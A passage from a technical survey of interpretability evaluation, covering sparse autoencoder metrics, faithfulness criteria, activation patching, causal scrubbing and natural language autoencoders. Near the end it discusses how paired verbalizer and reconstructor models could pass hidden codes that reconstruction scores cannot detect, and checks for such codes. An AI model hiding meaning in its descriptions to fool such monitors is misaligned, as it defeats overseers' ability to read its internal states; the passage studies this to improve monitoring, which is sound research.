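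A likely reason is that attention heads put their weight on the first token when no other token is relevant. An error in the copy at that position can therefore disturb predictions at many later positions, and the accuracy of the copy there does not measure this effect.

Such unusually large values, called massive activations, can also distort the score for a whole SAE. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 for exact copies and 0 for always guessing the mean activation. Delisle and Tan (2026) showed in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that one direction often accounts for most of the variance. In the middle layers of ten language models, its share was between 70% and 99.9%. If w is this share, the unexplained fraction U is

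U = w·U₁ + (1 − w)·U₂,

where U₁ is the unexplained fraction along the dominant direction and U₂ is the unexplained fraction in all the others. SAEs copy the dominant direction almost perfectly, so U is roughly (1 − w)·U₂.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the other directions together hold only about 0.11% of the variance. The SAEs failed to explain 33% of that, which is 0.04% of the total, so the reported FVE was 99.96%. The copies were missing a third of the variation that distinguishes most activations from one another, although this score alone would make them seem nearly exact.

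Delisle and Tan corrected this by removing the dominant direction before passing the activation to the SAE, then adding it back to the copy. Where one direction dominated, splicing in the new copies degraded the model's predictions by up to 44% less than splicing in a standard SAE's copies, with the same number of active directions. Standard SAEs had already copied the dominant direction accurately, so most of this gain probably comes from better copies of everything else. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a standard SAE used about 63 of its 64 active directions to represent the dominant one whenever a token had massive activations, leaving about one for everything else.

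The choice of distance can reverse the ranking of two SAEs. Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs on whitened activations, rescaled to make the variance more equal across directions. These SAEs had 39.4% less error outside the dominant direction than a standard SAE, but 2.4 times as much total error.

Not all published SAEs have this problem. For Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the unexplained fraction outside the dominant direction was typically only 2% to 5% larger than the reported fraction. For Qwen Scope, it was about 99 times as large, but the two fractions were nearly equal when Delisle and Tan excluded the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths. Qwen Scope's developers also excluded such activations during training, so its SAEs are much better on ordinary tokens than the unfiltered figure suggests.

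### Why "loss recovered" flatters a copy

Many researchers report the effect of splicing as loss recovered. A language model's loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. To calculate the score, researchers also measure the loss after ablation, which means replacing the activation with zeros or with its average:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_copy) / (L_ablated − L_original).

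The score is 1 if the copy leaves the loss unchanged and 0 if it raises the loss as much as the ablation does. Setting the residual stream to zero removes everything the earlier layers have computed, so almost any copy scores well by comparison.

If a model's loss is 3.0 normally and 3.2 with the copy, the copy makes the actual next token about 18% less probable in the geometric mean. The score depends on how much the ablation raises the loss.

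| Loss after ablation | Loss recovered by the same copy |
|---|---|
| 13.0 | 98% |
| 8.0 | 96% |
| 5.0 | 90% |

When Gao and colleagues spliced copies from their largest SAE, with 16 million directions, into GPT-4, the score was 98.2% with zeros as the baseline. But the loss was only as good as that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. They prefer this second comparison because it shows how much capability the model loses.

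High scores also make large differences look small. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of SAE on four language models with about a billion parameters each. SAEs trained separately for each model recovered 96.3% of the loss on average, and an earlier method that shares one dictionary between models recovered 92.5%. But the average KL divergence was 0.274 for the separate SAEs and 0.515 for the shared one. The scores do reflect this difference, since the unrecovered share of the loss was 3.7% for the separate SAEs and 7.5% for the shared one, but it is easy to overlook.

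Loss can miss changes that KL divergence detects, because it depends only on the probability given to the token that came next. Suppose the original model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the copy changes these to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token comes next, the loss is unchanged, but the KL divergence is 0.42. Averaging over a lot of text reduces this problem, since the other tokens will sometimes come next. If the original probabilities matched the true frequencies exactly, the average increase in loss would equal the average KL divergence. Real models are not that well calibrated, so a copy can make some predictions worse and others better, and the changes partly cancel in the loss.

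### Good averages and a worse result on one task

Replacing an activation with an approximate copy can damage a particular ability even when the average KL divergence is low. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) starts from the fact that two copies can be equally close to the original and equally sparse but preserve different information. For example, (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5) are both 0.5 away from (1, 1). A later layer that uses only the second coordinate would process the first copy exactly like the original and the second copy differently.

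Deshpande trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on GPT-2 Small with an extra penalty on differences between the predictions of two linear models. Both models are fitted to the same random target values, one using the original activations and the other using the SAE's copies. In three pairs of SAEs that differed only in this penalty, it reduced the disagreement between the linear models by 10.6% to 11.4%, while the squared error of the copies stayed about the same or fell slightly.

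These readers are fitted, but the model's own later layers are fixed, so the improvement may not carry over to the model's behaviour. It carried over slightly on 2,048 ordinary web texts, where KL divergence was 1% to 2.6% lower than with the standard SAEs. Deshpande then tested prompts in which the model must identify the recipient of something, such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to". Accuracy was lower with the new copies than with the standard ones in all three pairs, by 0.88 to 2.39 percentage points.

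The loss in accuracy is small, and the study covers one layer of a small model. But it shows that a method can improve the average over general text while making the later layers worse at a specific computation. Very little web text depends on tracking two names in this way, so the damage barely changes the average. Anyone using an SAE to explain a particular behaviour should therefore splice in the copies on prompts that require that behaviour.

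### Training on downstream effects

An SAE can be trained to preserve an activation's effect on later layers. End-to-end SAEs do this by minimising the KL divergence between the model's predictions with the original activation and its predictions with the copy. This loss doesn't penalise errors that leave the predictions unchanged, so the SAE can use its limited number of active directions to reduce the errors that change them.

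The training objective also affects what a splicing test can establish. A standard SAE isn't trained on the model's output, so a low KL divergence is independent evidence that the later layers treat a close copy like the original. An end-to-end SAE is trained to reduce that divergence, and its copies no longer have to be close to the originals. Lee and Heimersheim report that these SAEs generally combine a low KL divergence with a large Euclidean error, so their copies are far from the originals but lead to similar behaviour.

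The training objective compares only the final output, so the same predictions may also come from different internal steps. A variant of the method therefore also penalises errors in the activations of later layers. This rules out some copies that produce the same predictions through unusual steps, though it doesn't prove that every step is the same.

When Lee and Heimersheim moved an activation further in the direction of an end-to-end SAE's error, the KL divergence stayed low up to a distance of about 50 and then rose sharply. For comparison, two real activations in that layer are about 82 apart on average. With standard SAEs, the curve stayed close to the one for covariance-matched vectors. The low region for end-to-end SAEs probably reflects their training, which selects errors that have little effect on the later layers' output.

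They also expected the directions in an end-to-end SAE's dictionary to affect the output more than those of a standard SAE, because the training rewards effects on the output. They found the opposite among SAEs with similar numbers of active directions. They suggest that end-to-end SAEs may achieve their low KL divergence partly by using directions in which real activations hardly vary. If so, the copies would reproduce the model's predictions without resembling the states it normally computes. This is a hypothesis, and it is less clear whether it applies to the variant that also matches later activations.

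### Close copies built from the wrong parts

Researchers mostly train SAEs to learn which features a model uses, and they take accurate copies of activations as a sign that the dictionary contains those features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* with artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation had 100 coordinates and was a sum of about 20 features out of 3,200. The SAEs had as many directions as there were true features, and as many active at a time as each activation contained.

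When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of sparse autoencoder (SAE) explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, while the TopK type recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9%, while the other three recovered almost none but still explained about 67% of the variance. A close copy of an activation can thus be a sum of directions that have little to do with the features that produced the original. The experiment has no later layers, so it doesn't test whether a network would respond to the copy as it does to the original.

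Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, keeping some parts of the SAEs fixed at random values. In one version, each dictionary direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. In Gemma, this version explained 79% of the variance, while a fully trained SAE explained 85%. In splicing tests, this version came close to fully trained SAEs of the older ReLU type and sometimes did better.

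The researchers argue that these directions can't match the model's real features, because a random direction in a space with 2,304 dimensions is almost never that close to any given feature. This rules out an exact match but allows a partial one. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that starting point, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The restricted SAEs may therefore have learned a good deal about the real features.

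A stricter version, with completely fixed random directions, avoids this objection. It explained only about 57% of the variance in Gemma, so training the directions helps to produce closer copies. But judged by their copies' effect on the model's predictions, these SAEs did only modestly worse than fully trained ones. Later layers can evidently work fairly well with a sum of random directions if the encoder chooses suitable strengths. A successful splice is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary describes the parts the model itself uses.

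## Testing explanations by comparing or swapping representations

An SAE's dictionary is one kind of explanation of a model. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the sensible-looking explanations, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

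Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if the intermediate activations it implies also closely match the model's at each layer. This is the distinction between having the same behaviour and having the same mechanism. Explanatory faithfulness is the stricter requirement, and it needs a definition of a close match, so it has all the problems of choosing a distance measure.

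### Similar decisions and similar reasoning

People can't directly observe a model's reasoning in a form they understand, so every test of whether an explanation is faithful to that reasoning has to assume some link between the reasoning and something measurable. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three such assumptions behind published tests. One is that, for similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs.

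The "if and only if" combines two claims, and both have exceptions. The first is that similar decisions come from similar reasoning. The network that computes |h| with two ReLU units is a counterexample, because it uses different units to produce the same output for the states 0.01 and −0.01. In Qwen2-0.5B, many gates probably change sign inside a single activation plateau, where the output hardly changes. A faithful explanation at the level of units or gates would have to differ between such inputs, and a test based on the assumption would give it a lower score for differing.

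The second claim is that similar reasoning leads to similar decisions. In the original example with states A and B, the later layers apply the same linear map to both, yet the outputs are 10 and −10. The claim could be defended by counting the sign of the second coordinate as part of the reasoning, but if every difference that changes a decision counts as a difference in reasoning, the claim is true by definition and can't be used to test anything.

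Jacovi and Goldberg say that existing tests rely on the assumption, and they leave its validity for later work to examine. They consider it more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, since a single pair of inputs can disprove faithfulness, while proving it would require checking an enormous number of pairs. Even the disproof works only if the assumption holds for that pair. They also argue that any explanation simplifies the model and must therefore fail somewhere, so researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness on particular tasks or groups of inputs.

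### Close states and close explanations

Early stability tests compared the explanation for an input with the explanations for slightly altered copies of it. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that a network can process two nearby inputs differently even when it gives them the same label. In their example, a small network gave some altered inputs the same label as the original, although their hidden states moved far from the original's and close to those of the other class, so the explanation ought to change too.

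They therefore compare the change in the explanation with the change in the network's internal state. Their measure, relative representation stability, is

RRS = max ‖(e − e′) / e‖ / max(‖(h − h′) / h‖, ε).

Here e and e′ are the explanations for the original and altered inputs, and h and h′ are the corresponding hidden states. Each explanation is a list of importance scores for the input features. The divisions apply to each coordinate separately, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The outer maximum covers all altered inputs that keep the original label. A high value means the explanation changed much more than the hidden state did, which counts as instability.

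This improves on comparing inputs, but it still assumes that later layers process close states the same way. Take A = (10, 0.1) and B = (10, −0.1) again, and suppose the later layers now compute 100 times the absolute value of the second coordinate, using one ReLU unit for positive values and another for negative ones. Both outputs are 10, so with a threshold of 5 both inputs are labeled "yes". But A activates the first unit and B activates the second, so the boundary between them separates two ways of reaching the same label.

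Let the second coordinate be the difference between two input features, x₁ − x₂. Raising x₁ increases the output at A and decreases it at B. An explanation that reports the gradient, the effect of a small change in each feature, is (100, −100) for A and (−100, 100) for B. Both explanations are correct, but each entry changes by 200% from A to B, so the numerator of the formula is about 2.83.

| How the state is stored and compared | Change in the state | Instability |
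|---|---|---|
| A and B, divided by the length of A | 2% | 141 |
| A and B, each coordinate divided by its own value | 200% | 1.4 |
| The same states with 10 added to the second coordinate, each coordinate divided by its own value | 2% | 143 |

The published formula gives 1.4 for A and B only because the boundary happens to be at zero, where any change is large as a percentage. If the network stores the second coordinate with 10 added and the later layers subtract the 10, the computation is the same, but the score rises a hundredfold. An explanation that assigned the same importance scores to every input would get the best possible score, 0, without describing the network.

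Agarwal and colleagues tested seven explanation methods on data about credit, bail and income. SmoothGrad was the most stable on average, by 12.7%, but it averages gradients over many noisy copies of an input, which makes the explanations of neighbouring inputs more alike whether or not the network processes them alike. Its stability is therefore weak evidence that it is more faithful. Comparing which later units were on would put A and B far apart and avoid this particular mistake, but it would require access to the later layers as well as one hidden state.

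### Interchange interventions

Researchers can test some explanations by swapping activations, without measuring the distance between representations. If an explanation implies that two inputs are equivalent at some point in the network, swapping their activations at that point should not change the output. If it implies that the inputs differ there in a particular way, the swap should change the output in a predictable way.

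In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain the method with a network that adds three numbers from 0 to 9. The hypothesis is that the network stores the sum of the first two numbers at a location L₁ and the third number at L₂, and then adds the two stored values. To test this, a researcher runs the network on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and saves the activation at L₁, then runs it on a base input, (1, 2, 3), but overwrites L₁ with the saved activation. This form of activation patching is called an interchange intervention.

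The hypothesis predicts an output of 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Other hypotheses about L₁ predict different outputs.

| What the later layers take from L₁ | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Sum of the first two numbers | 12 |
| First number only | 9 |
| Sum of all three numbers | 15 |
| Nothing | 6 |

The 1,000 possible inputs give a million pairs of base and source. If the network's output matches the prediction for every pair, and the corresponding test of L₂ also succeeds, the algorithm correctly describes how the network responds to any change in these two quantities. In larger models, researchers test a sample of pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the model gives the predicted answer.

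Geiger and colleagues applied the method to models that judge the logical relation between two sentences containing words such as "every" and "no". A BERT model got 88% of a hard test set right, and swapping its representations showed that it partly followed the structure of a logical algorithm for the task. A simpler network got 46% right and showed no such structure.

### Causal scrubbing

In 2022 Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a test that makes all the swaps an explanation permits at once. The theory paper *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes the central step as an interchange intervention, which replaces one input's representation at a location (the base) with another input's (the source). The explanation must assign the same value to that location for both inputs. If the explanation is right, the model's performance should stay the same.

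On the addition task, the procedure starts at the output and works backwards. For the base input (1, 2, 3), it might take these steps:

| Part of the network | What the hypothesis requires | Random input that qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| L₁ | First two numbers add up to 3 | (0, 3, 8) |
| L₂ | Third number is 3 | (7, 5, 3) |
| Everything else that feeds the output | Nothing | (9, 4, 1) |

The procedure then repeats this inside each location. According to the hypothesis, L₁ depends only on the first two numbers. So the procedure computes the activation at L₁ from the 0 of one random input, the 3 of another and the third number of yet another, instead of taking it directly from a run on (0, 3, 8). If the hypothesis is right, the network still outputs 6, although its activations come from many inputs.

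Swapping activations can test what the later layers use, but measuring the distance between them can't. Suppose L₁ contains the sum of the first two numbers, but the later layers read that sum from a second copy elsewhere. The activations at L₁ for (1, 2, 3) and (0, 3, 8) could be identical, and a probe could read the sum perfectly. But an interchange intervention from (4, 5, 6) would leave the output at 6 instead of changing it to 12. Causal scrubbing would also detect the mistake. The second copy belongs to "everything else", so it would come from (9, 4, 1) and contain 13, making the output 16.

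A swap can also succeed between states that are far apart. If L₁ stores the third number too, in a direction that the later layers don't use, then the activations for (1, 2, 3) and (0, 3, 8) at L₁ are quite different but still interchangeable.

Redwood Research tested causal scrubbing on a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. The score was 100% if the loss stayed at its normal level and 0% if it rose to the level obtained by shuffling the labels. A hypothesis about which attention heads matter scored 84% or 88% when it included one of two sets of details about how some heads compute their results, and 72% when it included both. One run of the most detailed test combined activations from up to 51 inputs.

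A second experiment studied induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B after the next A. The standard account of how a two-layer model does this recovered only 35% of the model's performance. The score rose to 86% after the researchers allowed information to flow along several additional paths. The test thus revealed gaps in an account that had seemed convincing.

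### What a successful scrub leaves open

Causal scrubbing swaps two activations only if the explanation being tested assigns them exactly the same value. If a location encodes something continuous, such as how positive a review is, it won't swap activations from two reviews that are almost equally positive. Redwood Research considered a generalised version that would allow such swaps but had not solved all the conceptual problems. Testing whether nearby states are interchangeable therefore requires choosing how close two values must be to count as near, as it does when comparing representations by distance.

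An explanation can also pass by allowing very few swaps. If it assigns a different value to every input, the only permitted swap replaces an activation with itself. A more realistic case is an explanation of the adding network in which L₁ carries the first two numbers separately. The procedure would never swap the activations for (1, 2) and (0, 3), so it could not detect that the network keeps only their sum. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, ranks causal scrubbing as more permissive than a full test of causal abstraction, in which the explanation must also predict what happens when the value changes.

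If two features always occur together in the data, they permit the same swaps, so the test can't show which one the model uses. An incomplete explanation can also score too well if it omits a part of the model that usually pushes the output away from the right answer. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add details to an explanation to see whether the score falls.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, later wrote that its main contribution had been negative results about interpretability. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy examples, and recommended judging methods by their usefulness on practical tasks. This judgement applies more to the explanations than to the test, which is meant to give incomplete explanations low scores.

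The choice of replacement also matters. Researchers sometimes set an activation to zero or to its average to show that it is unimportant. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) argues that activations from other real inputs are the most principled replacement, because a zero vector is usually unlike anything the network has encountered. But even real activations can combine into an unnatural state, which is the basis of two objections to patching.

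### Patches that work through dormant directions

To swap one feature without replacing a location's whole activation, researchers patch only the component along one direction. They may find that direction by training it to produce the desired change in the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can produce that change even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

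In the smallest example, a network turns an input x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and then adds up the three units with weights 0, 2 and 1. The output is x, which comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second unit could affect the output but is dormant, because it is zero for every input.

Suppose a researcher patches from input 5 into a run on input 1, along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, just as it would if the patch had replaced the feature the network uses. But the third unit still contains 1. The output changed because the disconnected first unit differs between the two inputs, and patching along the combined direction turned that difference into activity in the dormant second unit.

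Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, using prompts where the model must work out who receives an object. They patched between prompts that mention the two names in opposite orders. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured by the difference in logits between the two names, and how often it made the model choose the wrong one.

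| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden units of one feedforward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing all the units in the feedforward block barely changed the model's preference for the right answer, slightly increasing it, but replacing one direction in the block nearly halved that preference. Most of this effect disappeared after removing the part of the direction that the block's output weights ignore. Such parts are easy to find because the block maps 3,072 hidden units to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space have no effect on the output. The direction in the residual stream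 kept most of its effect after the same removal, and earlier work on the circuit independently suggested that the model uses name order there.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They point out that the third unit in the small network fails the same check, even though it carries the signal. Part of its direction also has no effect on the output, because a change in the third unit can cancel one in the second. Without that part, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8, only 20% of the intended change. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the roles of the units in this network are arbitrary, since rotating the hidden state can make the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal.

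Wu and colleagues also consider changing 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything, not a misleading success. A drop in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50% in the preference for that name, although the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so a component that removes half of the preference is important even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

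Wu and colleagues' search gave about 4% in the feedforward block and 70% in the residual stream, closely matching Makelov and colleagues' measurements. Wu and colleagues show in their reply that removing the disconnected part isn't a reliable check by itself, but they don't explain why patching one direction has an effect when patching the whole block has none. The block might contain two signals about name order that normally cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely because the same coincidence would have to occur in a great many blocks. Comparing a patch along one direction with a patch of the whole component therefore seems a useful safeguard.

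### Patched states unlike any natural one

In the small network, every natural state has the form (x, 0, x), so no input produces (3, 2, 1). Grant and colleagues proved that patching individual coordinates almost always creates states that no input produces, if researchers try enough combinations. The only exceptions occur when the natural states fill a box whose sides line up with the axes. Suppose instead that the natural states of one class fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre.

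Three common patching methods each produced states whose distribution differed from that of natural states by more than natural states differed among themselves. The methods were adding the difference between two average activations, replacing activations with sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructions, and swapping learned directions.

Whether these deviations matter depends on the researcher's claim. Deviations that leave the output unchanged can mislead only about the steps between the patch and the output. Deviations are more serious when the patch activates a pathway that the network never uses naturally, or changes the network's behaviour in a context that the researcher didn't test. Activation plateaus offer some protection against small deviations, but much less against deviations along directions to which the model is sensitive.

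Grant and colleagues reduced the divergence by penalizing distance from natural states when training the map that defines the swap. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, this brought patched states closer to natural ones without making the swaps less accurate. In small artificial tasks, a modified penalty also improved results on unfamiliar inputs. Closeness is a useful check on the experiment because a patch that stays near natural states is less likely to have succeeded through processing the model doesn't normally use.

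The addition task allows an even simpler check. Putting the activation at L₁ from (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3) should create a state equivalent to the one for (4, 5, 3). Because (4, 5, 3) is a real input, a researcher can run the network on it and compare the two states. If they are far apart, L₁ may contain something besides the sum of the first two numbers, or other parts of the network may still reflect the original 1 and 2. Further swaps can show whether the later layers respond to the difference.

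### When the map does the work

A feature may also be spread over a location in a complicated way. In that case, researchers train an alignment map to convert the activation into new coordinates, swap some of these coordinates, and convert the result back. Most studies use a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require one.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can match any algorithm perfectly if the map's complexity is not limited. One assumption is that different inputs have different hidden states, which Nikolaou and colleagues proved for the last-token states of standard transformers. Roughly, a sufficiently flexible map can do all the computation that the explanation attributes to the network, by identifying the input from its state, computing what the algorithm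 would output after the swap, and selecting a state that makes the network produce that output.

This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used nonlinear maps to reach 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the task of identifying the recipient, even in untrained language models with random weights. Probes have a similar problem, since they can memorise random tags. But an alignment map also writes a new activation instead of only reading one, so even a causal test can succeed because of what the map has learned rather than what the model computes.

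Restricting the map to linear functions prevents this, but the test then misses anything a model stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance the two risks. Their results suggest running the same search on an untrained network as a control. In Pythia models, simpler maps achieved perfect accuracy as training progressed, so the complexity a map needs may itself be informative.

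Makelov and colleagues had also searched for a direction that changed one fact into another, such as which city a landmark is in, but trained the map on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues also argue that a map trained on one pair can succeed simply by making the model return the source's answer. Testing it on many new pairs would show whether it captures anything more general. Neither objection applies to causal scrubbing with locations chosen in advance, because it swaps activations directly, without training a map.

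### Testing for a shared algorithm without naming it

All these tests require a hypothesis about what the network computes. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without having to describe it. They call this relation between models interpretive equivalence.

Similarity scores alone can't settle the question, because two networks can compute the same function with very different representations. Sun and Toneva therefore measure how much representations vary when the algorithm stays the same, by creating variants of each model in which they change only components that do not contribute to the behaviour. They then check whether a variant's representations are closer to those of its own model or to those of the other model. If the two models share an algorithm, a variant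 should be closer to its own model about half the time, which gives a score, called congruity, of 1. If variants are always closer to their own model, congruity is 0 and the models probably use different algorithms.

To test the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and generated 100 transformers for each. Four algorithms sort the list and two count its entries. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate, so it was nearly impossible to tell from their answers which algorithm they used. Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between models with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting models and counting models.

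On the recipient task, average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. Some pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not fully explain why. The method also requires knowing which components are irrelevant, so a mistake in identifying the circuit would affect the result.

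The approach compares models rather than inputs, but it addresses a general weakness of distances. A distance between two representations is easier to interpret if a researcher knows how far apart they can be when the computation is the same.

### Criteria that rank explanations differently

Different tests of faithfulness can give their best scores to different explanations, even for the same model and input. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved this for three common criteria. Sufficiency measures how well the features named by an explanation support the prediction on their own. Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's score falls when those features are removed. Infidelity measures how badly an explanation's importance scores predict the effect of changing the input.

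Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.85 that a film review containing "great", "excellent" and "funny" is positive. One explanation of this prediction names "great", and another names "funny".

| Word named | Probability with only that word | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|
| "great" | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| "funny" | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The sufficiency and comprehensiveness measurements are both correct, though they rank "great" and "funny" differently. "Great" scores higher on sufficiency because it supports the prediction better on its own, but "funny" scores higher on comprehensiveness because no other word can replace it, while "excellent" can replace "great".

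Stability can conflict with these criteria too. In the example with A and B, the correct gradients had a very poor stability score under two of the three measurements, while constant importance scores were perfectly stable. Infidelity would reverse that ranking. If x₁ falls by 0.05 at A, the output falls by 5, exactly as the gradient (100, −100) predicts. Constant scores of (1, 1) predict a fall of 0.05.

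Some disagreements arise because a criterion is inadequate. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) studied explanations that describe an image model's state as a combination of concepts, such as parts of a car. Several existing measures rebuild the state from the concepts and run the rest of the model on it. Kumar and Ahuja gradually replaced the concepts with random ones, which should make any explanation less faithful. The earlier measures they compared failed this check. Their own measure passed; it predicts the output from a simple weighted sum of the concepts.

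But Shanklin and colleagues argue that even sound measurements would still disagree, because "faithful" doesn't specify what an explanation claims about a model or which comparisons are relevant to that claim. They discuss the notices US lenders must send to explain their principal reasons for refusing credit. Such a notice might mean that the listed reasons were enough to justify the refusal, or that the applicant would have had a better chance without them. Sufficiency is closer to a test of the first claim and comprehensiveness to a test of the second, so a lender has to decide what the notice means before anyone can measure whether it is faithful.

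## Scoring written explanations by rebuilding the activation

An explanation in ordinary English is easier to read than a circuit or a list of importance scores, but harder to test. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced a way to score such explanations in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from those words alone. A description scores higher when the rebuilt vector is closer to the original.

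### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h from one token position, usually in a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The activation replaces a word's embedding in a fixed prompt that asks for a description, and the verbalizer writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h. It reads only the description, and a learned affine map turns its activation at the last token into the rebuilt vector ĥ.

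Training scales every activation to length 1 and then minimises the average squared distance,

loss = E ‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor learns this by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions with a small reconstruction error more likely.

A plain copy of the model has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense at first. To give training a warm start, the researchers cut passages of text off at random points and ask Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize the features a language model would be using to predict the next token. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. During later training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from readable English.

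The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), the same score that is common for SAEs:

FVE = 1 − E ‖h − ĥ‖² / E ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the mean activation. The FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. At an FVE of 0.7, the typical distance between a rebuilt vector and the original is √0.3, or 55%, of the typical distance between an activation and the mean. The rebuilt vectors are therefore only moderately close.

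### From a nearby vector to a true description

If a text rebuilds a vector near the activation, we need three further assumptions to conclude that the text describes the state.

One assumption behind this score is that the rebuilt vector keeps what the later layers use. Take the earlier states A = (10, 0.1) and B = (10, −0.1), which lead to outputs of 10 and −10. From the description "the first coordinate is about 10", a reconstructor could produce (10, 0) for both states. This vector is only 0.1 away from each original, and if the first coordinate varies widely between inputs, the FVE is close to 1. But it leads to an output of 0. The description is true and scores almost perfectly, but it omits the second coordinate, which is all the later layers use.

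The inference also assumes that the reconstructor maps words to the same meanings a person does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee this. Suppose a verbalizer swaps "cat" and "dog" in every description and the reconstructor swaps them back. The rebuilt vectors and their scores stay the same, but a person reading the descriptions will confuse cats with dogs.

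Finally, the description has to be about something the model uses. Both probes and verbalizers can read information that later layers ignore. A verbalizer is also a full language model, so it might infer things that the activation does not contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this risk and point out that the training objective does not require a description to be readable or related in meaning to the activation.

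### The developers' own checks

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor depends little on exact wording or order. This check could miss a code in which one concept consistently stands for another, because a paraphrase or translation would preserve the wrong concept.

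They then used Claude Haiku 4.5 to split the descriptions into claims about the input text and check each one. Many of the claims were false, and the share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while the FVE rose. Claims about broad themes were right more often than claims about details. For example, the NLA's description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

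When the researchers deleted one claim at a time and rebuilt the activation, the error increased more for true claims than for false ones. Among the false claims, it increased more for those related to the text than for unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, and the researchers conclude that the reconstructor is only a weak check on individual claims.

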